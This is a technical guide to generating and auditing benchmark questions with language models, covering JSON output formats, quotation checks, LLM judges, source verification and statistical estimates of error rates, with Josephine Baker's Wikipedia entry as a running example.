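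Stronger models lose less accuracy when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues found that three recent closed models did about as well or slightly better with one. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared JSON with free text on hard maths problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with both. But Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with free text to 52.5% with JSON, although it had lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. Fan's JSON instructions demanded a long, detailed solution, and many of Haiku's replies ran out of tokens. Even Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, though this was a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

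Stronger models have come out since, and writing a question from a passage takes less reasoning than competition maths, so the loss in accuracy should be smaller with a current model. Lee and colleagues, Fan and Ray all found that models recovered much of the lost accuracy when they worked in ordinary text first and then converted the result to JSON. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

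### Why the order of the fields matters

The Baker schema puts the evidence before the answer because a model can't change what it has already written. If the answer came first, the model would have to find a quotation to match it.

The order of the JSON fields makes a large difference on reasoning problems. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, gave GPT-4o logic puzzles and asked for JSON with two fields, "reasoning" and "answer". The model got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. Dhaval Singh, in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, ran a similar test on school maths problems. Putting the answer first lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 94.2% to 31.8% and GPT-4o's from 95.8% to 53.8%.

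These are older models that don't reason before they reply. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* presents the argument that order should matter less for models that do reason first, since they can work out the answer before writing any JSON. The experiments also don't test copying from a passage, which is easier than solving a maths problem. Even so, putting the evidence first has no drawback.

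The builder should also check that the fields stay in order. A JSON object has no official order, so a validator will accept the fields in any sequence. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, traced a drop in Gemini's scores to software that sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". The same sorting would put "answer" first in the Baker schema. Renaming the fields "a_evidence", "b_question" and "c_answer" would keep the answer last.

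*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), however, reports that changing only the wording of field names raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. It is best to choose the names before testing the prompt and not change them afterward.

### Large schemas

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) at Contextual AI, another company in the field, tested much larger schemas in *ExtractBench*. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had to extract data from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of the 210 replies were valid. When the providers' own systems enforced the schema, only 77 were.

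This happened largely because providers support only part of the JSON Schema standard and reject schemas they consider too complex. When a 31-field schema for résumés was in the prompt, 26 of 42 replies were valid. With enforcement, none were, because every provider rejected the schema. A 369-field schema for financial reports produced no valid replies either way.

A provider that rejects a schema returns an error message immediately, so one trial call to each provider before the main run will show whether it accepts the schema. The limits applied to models from 2025 and may have changed since.

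Large forms cause trouble without enforcement too. GPT-OSS 120B always returned valid JSON in the ordering test. But in AI4RA's *Structured-output ablation* (2026), where it filled in a 41-field form from research grant notices with only a prompt as guidance, none of its replies were strictly valid.

The length of the reply matters as well as the number of fields. In ExtractBench, the schema for research papers had only 16 fields, but the long lists of references made the replies very long, and only 39% were valid. This is a reason to ask for one item per call, or at most a few. If a model returns fifty items in one reply and omits a bracket, the program may lose all fifty.

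### A working procedure

1. Keep the schema flat, with no objects inside other objects. Three wrong options can be three text fields.
2. Let the model reason before it writes the JSON, and allow enough tokens for both.
3. Enforce the schema if the provider accepts it and a small trial shows no loss of quality.
4. Parse and validate every reply anyway, because a reply can still run out of tokens.
5. Check the values, starting with whether the quotation is in the passage.
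6. If the reply is invalid, send it back with the error message, at most twice.
7. Log every attempt, including the ones that fail.

The message for step 6 can be short:

```
Your reply did not fit the schema.
Field: source_id
Problem: '255083' is not of type 'integer'
Return the whole item again and change nothing else.
```

Castillo's program for the logic puzzles tried up to three times, but sent the same prompt each time. Including the error in the next prompt tells the model what to correct. The program should then repeat all the checks, since the model may have altered the question while fixing the format. Ray points out that retries help with invalid JSON but not with wrong answers in valid JSON.

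Retries work best on random failures. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failing, three attempts would all fail for only about one item in 8,000. But retries won't help if the same 5% of passages fail every time. You can tell which is happening from a log that records the passage, the attempt number, the full reply, the error, and whether the passage contains a formula, a quotation or a table. An empty list shouldn't count as a failure if the prompt lets the generator return one for a passage with nothing worth asking about.

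### What happens to the test when failed items disappear

The easiest way to deal with stubborn failures is to drop them, but some passages are much harder to put into JSON than others.

JSON uses quotation marks to mark the end of a text field, so any inside the text need a backslash in front. Suppose a passage reads `Baker called her family "the Rainbow Tribe".` If the model forgets the backslash and the schema isn't enforced, the reply won't parse. If the schema is enforced, the software treats the first quotation mark inside the text as the end of the field, and the evidence becomes `Baker called her family`. This is valid JSON, and long enough for the schema above.

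Wikipedia's editors write formulas in LaTeX, whose commands begin with a backslash. In JSON, a model must double that backslash, writing `\\beta` for `\beta`. If it doesn't, `\alpha` causes a parsing error, because `\a` has no meaning in JSON. `\beta` is worse, because `\b` means a backspace, so the reply parses but the formula now contains an invisible character followed by "eta".

**Long tables.** A model that copies one as evidence may reach the token limit before it finishes.

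Suppose a builder asks for one item from each of 1,000 passages, of which 800 are plain text and 200 contain one of these things. If 2% of the plain passages fail and 30% of the others do, 784 and 140 items remain. The awkward passages have gone from 20% of the test to 15.2%. This is what could happen to the scores of two models:

| Model | Plain passages | Awkward passages | All 1,000 items | The 924 that remain |
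|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| B | 88% | 70% | 84.4% | 85.3% |

Both scores are too high, and the order of the models has changed. If $f$ is the share of awkward passages before the losses, $f'$ their share afterwards, and $s_{plain}$ and $s_{awk}$ a model's scores on the two kinds, the score rises by

$$(f - f')(s_{plain} - s_{awk})$$

Dropping items does no harm on average if both kinds of passage fail equally often or are equally difficult for the models being tested. Neither condition is likely to hold for formulas and tables.

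Weighting can correct part of this. If each remaining awkward item counts 200/140 times and each plain one 800/784 times, model A's expected score is 84.0% again. But this assumes that the remaining items are typical of their kind, and the remaining tables are probably the short ones. Ferguson and colleagues found that 72.9% of the fields in valid replies were right, compared with 4.6% of all fields, and they likewise caution that the valid replies tended to come from the easier documents.

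It is better to recover the items. The program can number the sentences in each passage, ask the model for the number of the one that supports the answer, and then copy that sentence from the passage. The model no longer has to reproduce quotation marks or formulas in the evidence, and table rows can be numbered too. For passages that still fail, the builder can write the items by hand or report how many of each kind were lost.

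## How is each answer tied to its source?

When an item cites a quotation as evidence, the builder relies on three things:

- The quotation is in the source.
- The quotation supports the answer key.
- The answer key is true.

Each of these can be true without the next being true. For example, the Baker entry has a sentence about the sensation that *Un vent de folie* caused in Paris in 1927. A generator could quote that sentence exactly as evidence that Baker first wore the banana skirt in that revue, but the sentence contains nothing about when she first wore it.

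The words "They divorced in 1925" support the answer 1925 to the question "In which year did Josephine Baker divorce William Baker?", but the year may be wrong. According to a later passage in the same entry, Baker couldn't marry Giuseppe Abatino, who became her manager at the start of her career in France, because she had not yet divorced William Baker. She opened in Paris in October 1925, so both statements can be true only if the divorce went through in the last weeks of that year.

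An item is grounded if its quotation is genuine and supports the key, whether or not the key is true. A program can check the quotation, and a language model can judge the support, but checking the truth takes evidence from outside the source. (With a knowledge graph, a query does the work of the quotation.)

### Is the quotation real?

Generators make small copying errors, so requiring an exact match would reject some good items. Shashidhar and colleagues therefore score each quotation in YourBench with PartialRatio, which measures how closely the quotation matches the most similar part of the passage.

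RapidFuzz, a Python library for comparing strings, lines up the shorter text with different stretches of the longer one and compares them. If $q$ is the quotation and $w$ is a stretch of the passage, their similarity is

$$\text{ratio}(q, w) = \frac{2M}{|q| + |w|}$$

where $|q|$ and $|w|$ are the lengths in characters and $M$ is the largest number of characters that the two share in the same order. PartialRatio is the highest ratio for any stretch. The library multiplies it by 100, so a threshold of 0.85 has to be entered as 85.

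Suppose a generator copies the sentence about Baker's birth but changes "McDonald" to "MacDonald". The quotation now has 74 characters. The best stretch of the passage is the original sentence, which has 73, plus the space after it. All 73 characters of the sentence appear in the quotation in order, so the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 73}{74 + 74} = 0.99$$

An item may have several quotations, so YourBench averages their scores:

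$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{PartialRatio}(q_i, c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of quotations and $c$ is the chunk. YourBench discards the item if the average is below 0.85.

Two items about Baker's honours show what passes the check. One sentence in the entry lists the Resistance Medal from the French Committee of National Liberation, the Croix de Guerre from the French military and the Legion of Honour from General Charles de Gaulle.

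- **A wrong answer with a perfect quotation.** The question is "Who awarded Josephine Baker the Croix de Guerre?", the key is "Charles de Gaulle", and the evidence is the whole sentence, copied exactly. The score is 1.00. The item would also pass a check that the answer appears in the quotation.
- **A quotation with an extra "not".** The question is "True or false: Josephine Baker received the Resistance Medal", and the key is "False". The evidence is "After the war, Baker was not awarded the Resistance Medal by the French Committee of National Liberation". Without "not" and the space after it, this has 100 characters, so the score is 100/104, or 0.96.

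Adding "not" to a quotation of $L$ characters gives a score of about $L/(L+4)$, which reaches 0.85 once $L$ is 23. Almost any full sentence is long enough. Other small changes also get scores that have little to do with the harm they cause:

| Change to the quotation | Score | Result | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "McDonald" becomes "MacDonald" | 0.99 | Pass | Almost none |
| "In 1937, Baker married Frenchman Jean Lion" becomes "In 1947, ..." | 0.98 | Pass | Wrong year |
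| "not" added to the sentence about the medal | 0.96 | Pass | Opposite meaning |
| "Freda Josephine McDonald" left out of the sentence about Baker's birth | 0.75 | Fail | None for a question about her birthplace |

The last quotation fails because it skips words in the middle. PartialRatio compares it with source passages of the same length, and no passage that short contains both ends of the sentence.

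Averaging the scores also hides errors. If three of an item's four quotations are perfect, the fourth can score as low as 0.40 and the item still passes. An invented sentence can easily score that high, because any two English sentences share many letters in the same order. Using the lowest score instead of the average would fix this.

Shashidhar and colleagues also compared generators by their average citation scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open-weight models were among the strongest, and Qwen2.5 32B scored well at a fraction of the top models' cost. A builder who only needs accurate copying from the source can therefore use a cheaper generator, but the scores don't measure whether the answers are correct.

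Fuzzy matching is more useful for correcting quotations than for accepting inexact ones. A program can first search for the exact words, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation-mark style. If that fails, it can use PartialRatio to find the closest sentence in the source and replace the quotation with it. The evidence for the medal question would then no longer contain "not", and whoever checks the item next would see that the evidence contradicts the answer key.

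RapidFuzz is guaranteed to find the best position only for quotations of up to 64 characters. For longer ones, it tries only positions suggested by matching runs of text, which is faster but can miss the best one. If a long quotation narrowly fails to match, it is worth searching again with a shorter piece of it.

Even if a program copies numbered sentences from the source, so that every quotation is genuine, the model can pick the wrong sentence. Each item therefore still needs a check that the evidence supports the answer key.

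### Does the quotation support the answer?

The usual way to check support is to give an LLM judge the evidence and a statement, and ask whether one supports the other. An item contains a question and a key instead of a statement, so it helps to combine them first:

```
Statement: Josephine Baker received the Croix de Guerre
           from Charles de Gaulle.
Evidence: {quotation}

Does the evidence support every part of the statement?
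Use only the evidence, not your own knowledge.
Reply "full", "partial" or "none", and list any part of the
statement that the evidence does not support.
```

The fault in the Croix de Guerre item is easy to see when it is written out like this. The sentence mentions both the medal and the general, but it credits the medal to the French military.

The middle verdict is useful because many quotations are just too short. Suppose the statement is "Josephine Baker first wore the banana skirt in *La Folie du jour*" and the quotation is "Baker first wore her iconic banana skirt costume". The revue's name comes earlier in the same source sentence, so the builder only needs to lengthen the quotation. A judge that can answer only yes or no would group this item with invented answers. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (2024) criticizes earlier automatic measures for this,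 and compares them with human judgments of full, partial and no support.

A builder can also run the judge twice, once with the quotation and once with the whole passage. If only the passage supports the answer key, the quotation needs replacing. If neither does, the key is wrong or came from another source.

A judge that can see the answer key may accept it too readily. One way to avoid this is to give the judge only the question and the passage, then compare its answer with the key. This also catches some questions with two answers, since a second judge may give the other one.

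Khudov had Claude, GPT and Gemini read each wine question with its source fact and vote on whether the marked answer was correct. He dropped a question if at least two of them disagreed with the marked answer, which removed 47 of 3,670 questions. Some questions with wrong marked answers still reached the final evaluation, where he found them among those that every tested model had missed. Judges make mistakes, and a panel that sees only the stored fact cannot tell when that fact is wrong.

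### Checking the pages behind Wikipedia

The checks so far stop at the encyclopedia entry. In IRB, Do and colleagues go back to the pages that Wikipedia's editors cite:

1. Find the sentences that have footnotes, and keep only complete ones with a subject, a verb and an object. This removes section titles that happen to have a footnote.
2. Split each sentence at its footnotes, because the parts may have different sources.
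3. Have a model rewrite each part so that it makes sense alone. The model gets the title and introduction of the entry, the surrounding sentences and the date of the last update, and may not add anything from its own knowledge.
4. Download the text of every web page that the footnotes link to.
5. Ask a model whether each page supports the claim, and keep the claim if at least one does.

One sentence in the Baker entry contains two claims with different footnotes:

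| Part of the sentence | Footnote | Rewritten to stand alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's official website identifies the vaudeville drummer Eddie Carson as her biological father | 20 | Josephine Baker's official website names the drummer Eddie Carson as Josephine Baker's father. |
| both Carson and Carrie McDonald were vaudeville performers | 19 | The drummer Eddie Carson and Carrie McDonald, the mother of Josephine Baker, both performed in vaudeville. |

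Splitting the sentence into claims matters because a page about Carson's career might support one claim but not the other. A judge given the whole sentence would have to reject it, even though each claim may have a good source.

The rewriting can introduce new errors. If the model shortened the claim about the website to "Eddie Carson was Josephine Baker's father", the judge would pass it because the website still supports it. But the shorter claim may be false, since the father's identity is disputed according to the entry.

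Rewriting can also make a good claim fail. The claim about vaudeville now identifies Carrie McDonald as Baker's mother, a detail missing from the original. The judge in IRB accepts only claims that the page supports fully and explicitly, so it should reject this one if the cited page doesn't mention the relationship. The model should therefore add only enough to identify the people and events.

Do and colleagues found that the downloaded text failed to support a "non-negligible" share of the claims. Some pages were offline, and some loaded their text dynamically, after the program had saved the page. Others had the evidence in video or audio, which a text-only program can't use. Wikipedia's editors were rarely at fault.

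A failed check is therefore weak evidence that Wikipedia is wrong. It helps to record the reason for each failure, because the remedies differ:

| Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The page is offline | Try an archived copy, which many Wikipedia references link to |
| The saved text is empty or very short | Load the page in a real browser |
| The evidence is in a video, recording or image | Transcribe it or drop the claim |
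| The full text is there but doesn't support the claim | Read it, since Wikipedia may be wrong |

Dropping every failed claim would also change what the test covers. IRB relies on web addresses, so it cannot download a source when a footnote gives only a book and page number, as many of the footnotes about Baker's childhood and war work do. A question set made from her entry this way would favour whatever magazines and museums have put online. Do and colleagues had less of this problem because they used only articles from 2024 and 2025, which are more likely to cite online news.

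Human reviewers checked 200 finished items and rejected only one because of its answer, which wasn't unique. This shows that the question-writing step rarely spoils an answer. But the reviewers judged the answers against the rewritten claims, so they would have missed any mistakes in the claims themselves.

### Source addresses and grades

In Khudov's wine test, each fact has its evidence attached before any questions are written. The program that saves the facts rejects any fact without a verified web address and grades each source as official, authoritative or reliable.

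The grades help decide which facts to check first and which source to prefer when two conflict. They also show where a test is weakest. For example, official sources supplied 31% of the facts about the wine business but only 9% of those about individual producers.

A grade applies to the publisher, though, and a publisher can be authoritative on one question but not another. INAO, the French agency that regulates wine names, decides which areas may use an appellation, so its register can hardly be wrong about that, but Josephine Baker's official website could be wrong about who her father was. Khudov's middle grade is also very broad, covering both Wikipedia articles and peer-reviewed papers. It includes a Hugging Face collection of wine reviews that supplied 8.5% of the facts, although his description puts such datasets in the lowest grade.

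A source address doesn't guarantee that the program read the source correctly. One early program searched Wikidata for wine regions by following chains of administrative areas, and it put Austrian regions into the collection on Bordeaux, even though the addresses of those entries could all have been genuine. Khudov switched to the direct relation between a place and its country, which solved the problem but lost about 3% of the entries in border regions.

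Requiring an address for every fact also takes a lot of work. Khudov needed 35 collecting programs and had to rebuild 19 after finding that they contained invented facts. Language models cost only $783 for the whole project, so the main expense was probably the labour of writing and checking those programs.

The addresses can also stop working, and Khudov archived only the official pages. Wikipedia and Wikidata, which supplied about 65% of the facts, keep old versions of their pages, but journals and association websites may not. Because he stores facts only as paraphrases, if a page goes offline and nobody has archived it, there is no original wording for PartialRatio to compare with the key.

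Even a page that stays online may change. Khudov's facts date from 1 April 2026, and he plans to collect them again each year because vineyards change owners and governments revise the rules.

### When is a second source worth checking?

An error in the source matters more in a closed-book test than in an open-book one. In an open-book test, the answer key should match the passage even if the passage is wrong, because a model that gave the true answer from memory would have ignored the text it was supposed to read. In a closed-book test, the key has to be true, because otherwise the test penalises correct answers that contradict the source.

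A second source helps with closed-book tests only if it is independent of the first. Suppose 2% of the facts in a source are wrong, so a test of 1,000 items has about 20 wrong answer keys. If a second source has the same error rate and its errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same fact less than once in 1,000 items (0.02 × 0.02). The builder would have to read the roughly 40 items on which the sources disagree. But if the second source copied half of its facts from the first, about 10 of the wrong keys would go undetected, because the copies contain the same errors.

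Finding independent sources is harder than it looks. Editors and programs copy many facts between Wikipedia and Wikidata, so Wikidata doesn't count as an independent check on Wikipedia. The biography that places Baker's birth in the Female Hospital takes this from St. Louis city records, so the two count as one source on that point.

Checking every item twice is rarely practical, but some deserve it:

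- **Entries that contradict themselves.** The date of Baker's divorce from William Baker is an example. A model can compare each key with the rest of the entry, which costs far less than a search elsewhere.
- **Claims with "first", "only" or "most".** The entry describes Baker as the first Black woman to star in a major motion picture. One earlier film would make that false, and an entry about Baker is the wrong place to look for it.
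- **Facts from an interested party.** Eddie Carson's place on Baker's official website is a reason to look for someone else's account.
- **Questions that strong models all miss.** More than half of those that Khudov reviewed were faulty.

That last group is easiest to search when the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, because the builder then has a specific alternative to look up. The key could still be right, since the models may all have learned the same popular mistake from the web.

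If good sources still disagree, the builder can drop the question or name the source in it. For example, "Who was Josephine Baker's father?" has no safe reference answer, so the builder could instead ask, "Whom does Josephine Baker's official website name as her father?" That question has a safe answer, but it tests whether a model knows the website.

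## How many items are wrong, and how large a sample shows it?

No check catches every bad item, so a builder needs to know how many are left. The most reliable way is to have people read a random sample and count the faults, but few teams publish the result. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), only 18% of publications that used human annotators gave an error rate.

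### Sixteen older sets

Zhang and colleagues did the largest audit of questions about knowledge graphs, reading over 1,000 items from 16 sets. They took 300 items from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the other 14. Two annotators judged each item separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

The reported average is 57% correct (the rows of the paper's table average closer to 56%), but the sets differ widely. WebQSP scored 52% and CWQ 49.3%. These two matter most because about 30 papers on systems that look up answers in graphs used one or both between 2023 and 2025. MetaQA, a set of questions about films, scored lowest at 20%.

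The faults fall into six groups:

| Fault | Question | Answer key | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to? | Chelsea Clinton | The key is the daughter, not her husband |
| Outdated key | Who is currently the creative director at the house of Chanel? | Karl Lagerfeld | He died in 2019 |
| Incomplete key | The British coat of arms has which heraldic supporters included? | Lion | The unicorn is missing |
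| Ambiguous question | What was the book written by Charles Darwin? | A list of 153 entries, 94 of them different | Darwin wrote many books |
| Trivial question | What is the area code of Berlin? | 030 | It takes one lookup and no reasoning |
| Unanswerable question | Which author wrote editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband"? | Brad Pitt | There is no such book |

A trivial question can have a correct answer key, so the percentages don't reflect triviality. FreebaseQA had the highest share of correct answers, 98.7%, and some of the easiest questions.

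Part of the 43% comes from answer keys that were right at the time but are now out of date. WebQSP dates from 2016, the year its knowledge graph, Freebase, stopped receiving updates. Some of the judgements are also debatable. The annotators objected to "What is measured in Scoville units?" because the key, "pungency", leaves out "spiciness", but a grader that accepts synonyms would mark either answer correct.

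New sets can be just as bad. Dynamic-KGQA, which language models wrote in 2025, scored 45%. One of its questions asks which American professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison worked in the city where Charles V. Bardeen died. The key gives one name, but any American professor at that university would be a correct answer.

### Audits of newly generated sets

Four teams have had people check a sample of the questions they generated. The questions come from KGQAGen-10k by Zhang and colleagues, IRB by Do and colleagues, YourBench by Shashidhar and colleagues, and *LiveCLKTBench* by Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025). For *LiveCLKTBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote multiple-choice questions about recent films, music videos and sports matches.

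| Set | Sample | Raters | What they checked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGQAGen-10k | 300 items at random | Two per item, then discussion | The key is factually correct and the question is clear | 289 (96.3%) |
| IRB | 200 items at random | Two students per item, then discussion | The question is well formed and needs all its facts, and the key is valid and unique | 189 (94.5%) |
| YourBench | 2,000 items, spread over generators, subjects, difficulty levels and question types | Three per item out of 20, majority vote | The question is clear, sensible and answerable from the source | About 85% |
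| LiveCLKTBench | Every question about 20% of its films, songs and matches | Three students per item, all of whom had to agree | The question is specific and fits the source, and the source confirms the key | 95.2% |

Guo and colleagues don't give the size of their sample, but their percentages fit 84 questions. If so, they dropped one because the raters disagreed, and 79 of the other 83 passed.

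The four sets can't be ranked by the last column, because the raters judged different things. YourBench's written criteria cover the question but not whether the key is true, so the banana-skirt item with the key *Un vent de folie* could pass. The IRB raters judged each key only against the rewritten claim, and they skipped the key when they rejected the question. They therefore didn't check the keys of the ten malformed questions, and found one bad key among the 190 they did check.

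The samples also come from different stages of production. The 96.3% for KGQAGen-10k applies to the items left after a query had removed 30% of them, and in LiveCLKTBench a second model had already removed questions that broke the rules. The YourBench figure averages 26 generators, some of them small and cheap.

Finally, the teams handled disagreement between raters differently. Items on which raters disagree are more likely to be faulty, so dropping them raises the pass rate. Guo and colleagues dropped only one such item, and counting it as a failure would make their pass rate 94.0%. With harder material, dropping these items could have a much larger effect.

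### What 300 items can show

Zhang and colleagues found 11 faulty items in 300, an error rate of 3.7%. Another 300 items from the same set would probably have given a slightly different rate. A confidence interval describes how far the sample's rate might be from the true rate. If someone drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

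The Wilson interval works well for rates near 0% or 100%. With $p$ for the error rate in the sample, $n$ for the number of items and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 11 errors in 300 items, this gives

$$\frac{0.0431 \pm 0.0222}{1.0128}$$

or 2.1% to 6.4%. KGQAGen-10k has 10,787 items, so between about 220 and 700 of them are probably wrong.

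The formula in many textbooks, $p \pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives 1.5% to 5.8% here. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, strongly advise against it because it performs poorly near 0% and 100%, and a good test should have an error rate near 0%. If the sample contains no errors, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the test certainly has no errors. They prefer an exact interval, which tends to be slightly too wide. For this sample it runs from about 1.8% to 6.5%, so the choice between exact and Wilson makes little difference.

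If the sample is more than about a tenth of the test, both versions need a correction, because every item that people read leaves fewer unread items that could be faulty. If people read all 200 items of a small test, they can count the faulty ones instead of estimating the number.

Small samples give much wider intervals:

| Errors found | Error rate in the sample | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
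| 2 of 60 | 3.3% | 0.9% to 11.4% |
| 11 of 300 | 3.7% | 2.1% to 6.4% |
| 37 of 1,000 | 3.7% | 2.7% to 5.1% |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many items.

The audit checked only 60 items from most of the older sets, so the true figure for Dynamic-KGQA, which scored 45%, could be anywhere from 33% to 58%. Seven of the sets scored between 61% and 72%, and the interval for the lowest of these, 49% to 73%, contains the other six scores. The audit is good evidence that many of the sets are badly flawed, but it can't rank those seven.

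A sample with no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of drawing $n$ good items in a row is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $e$ gives approximately

$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By this rule, a sample of 60 items with no errors still allows an error rate of up to about 5%, and a sample of 300 allows up to about 1%. Göpfert and colleagues found no mistakes in 100 of their 1.2 million quantities, so the full set could still contain up to about 36,000. Gill and colleagues' best prompt produced 16 valid DROP questions out of 16. The rule allows an invalid rate of up to 19% for that prompt, which is consistent with the 11.3% in their next batch.

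When a builder only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough, without estimating its error rate, Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection that can need up to 50% fewer items. The builder chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how often a wrong decision is tolerable. A search then finds the smallest sample that meets these requirements.

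To pass batches with 2% errors at least 95% of the time and batches with 10% errors at most 5% of the time, a reviewer can read 89 items from each batch and accept it if no more than four are wrong. This test suits a builder who generates questions in batches and wants to catch a bad prompt early. It doesn't replace the published error rate, because a pass shows only that the batch's error rate is probably below 10%.

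### Which items to read

The sample has to be random. Khudov reviewed wine questions that every model had missed and found more than half of them faulty, but that rate can't be applied to the whole wine test. Similarly, Klie and colleagues say that programs that search for likely errors help with repairs, but that an error rate based on what they find is likely to be biased.

Error rates can also differ a lot within one collection, so an average can hide a test with many errors. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit by language models that removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic test questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a test about culture to 18.2% for a medical test.

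The solution is to divide the items into groups, by subject or question type, and draw a random sample from each. Small or risky groups can get more than their share. To find the error rate of the whole test, weight each group's rate $p_h$ by its share of the test $W_h$:

$$p = \sum_h W_h\,p_h$$

Say a test has 9,000 single-fact questions and 1,000 multi-hop questions:

| Group | Share of the test | Items read | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
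|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact | 90% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Multi-hop | 10% | 100 | 15 | 15% | 9.3% to 23.3% |

Weighting each error rate by its question type's share of the test gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15%, or 3.3%. Dividing the total errors by 300 would give 6.3%, nearly twice as much, because multi-hop questions make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the test. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 multi-hop questions, too few to estimate their error rate well.

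Even a large sample leaves few items per group once it is divided into many groups. If YourBench's 2,000 questions were split evenly across the 26 generators, each had about 77. The intervals for the share of invalid questions would then be about 1% to 11% for o3-mini, which ranked first, and 5% to 19% for DeepSeek V3, which ranked sixth. The difference between them may be real, but this sample is too small to confirm it.

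Items from the same source aren't independent either. If a generator misreads the passage about Baker's divorce, it may write three bad questions from that passage. Guo and colleagues checked all the questions about 16 films, songs and matches. By the count above, three questions failed because the source didn't confirm the key. All three were about films, possibly the same one. An ordinary interval for 4 errors in 83 runs from 1.9% to 11.7%, but the true uncertainty is probably greater, because the sample behaves more like 16 observations than 83. Drawing one question per source avoids this problem.

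### Do the raters agree?

An error rate is only as good as the people who judge the items. Having two people judge each item shows how often they agree, but raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose two people check 100 items:

| | Rater B: valid | Rater B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: valid | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: invalid | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 items. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct the observed agreement $P_a$ for the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce:

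$$\frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. The two measures differ in how they estimate chance:

| | Chance agreement | In this example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater hands out verdicts at random, at their own usual rates | 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "valid" verdicts | 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113 | 0.91 |

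Agreement on the same 100 items looks poor by kappa and excellent by AC1. Kappa is known to drop when nearly all items belong to one category, which is why Shashidhar and colleagues chose AC1. But the low kappa also reflects real disagreement. Of the ten items that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only two. The raters agree that most of the test is fine but disagree about which items are bad, which is what the audit was supposed to find out. It is best to publish the table itself, or at least both coefficients.

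Rater agreement for YourBench was 0.71 by AC1, which counts as substantial on the usual scale. The corresponding raw agreement and kappa depend on the share of individual votes that were "valid". If the share was 80%, two raters would have agreed on about 80% of the questions, and kappa would be about 0.38. If it was 85%, they would have agreed on about 78%, and kappa would be only 0.15. The figure of 85% valid questions is therefore a reasonable average, but the label on any single question is less certain.

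Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because the same misleading passage can fool all of them. Raters who check a closed-book test should be able to consult sources other than the passage.

### What bad items do to a score

Suppose a share $e$ of the items is bad. A model gets a share $a$ of the good items right, and on the bad ones it matches the faulty key with probability $b$. Its observed score is

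$$\text{observed score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

If 4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. *Jais 3* cites a ceiling of about 96% for ArabicMMLU, an Arabic counterpart of MMLU, and an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Once models score close to the ceiling, the remaining differences in their scores are weak evidence of differences in ability.

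The formula can also be used to estimate a model's true accuracy from its measured score. If a model scores 87% on KGQAGen-10k and never matches a wrong answer key, its true accuracy is 88.8% if 2.1% of the keys are wrong and 93.0% if 6.4% are. This 4.2-point uncertainty, which comes from auditing only 300 items, is larger than many of the differences between models that papers report.

If $b$ is the same for every model, bad items lower all the scores and shrink the gaps, but the order stays the same. With WebQSP's error rate of 48%, a true gap of 10 points would look like 5. The order can change if $b$ differs:

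| Model | Accuracy on good items | Matches with bad keys | Observed score with 10% bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 81.0% |
| B | 85% | 60% | 82.5% |

Model B could be an older model that still names Karl Lagerfeld as Chanel's designer, or one that was trained on the test. It could also have learned the same common mistake as the generator.

Grading errors are a separate problem because they lower the score on good items. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. On three tests made from public exercises, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In one of the others, its answer for the tension in a rope was $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the key was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The grading program gave it no points, although the two expressions are equal.

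### Experts make mistakes too

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test the strongest models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check each question and its key, and had models attempt every question eight times as a further signal. They accepted 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some of the corrected items had faults only in the worked solution.

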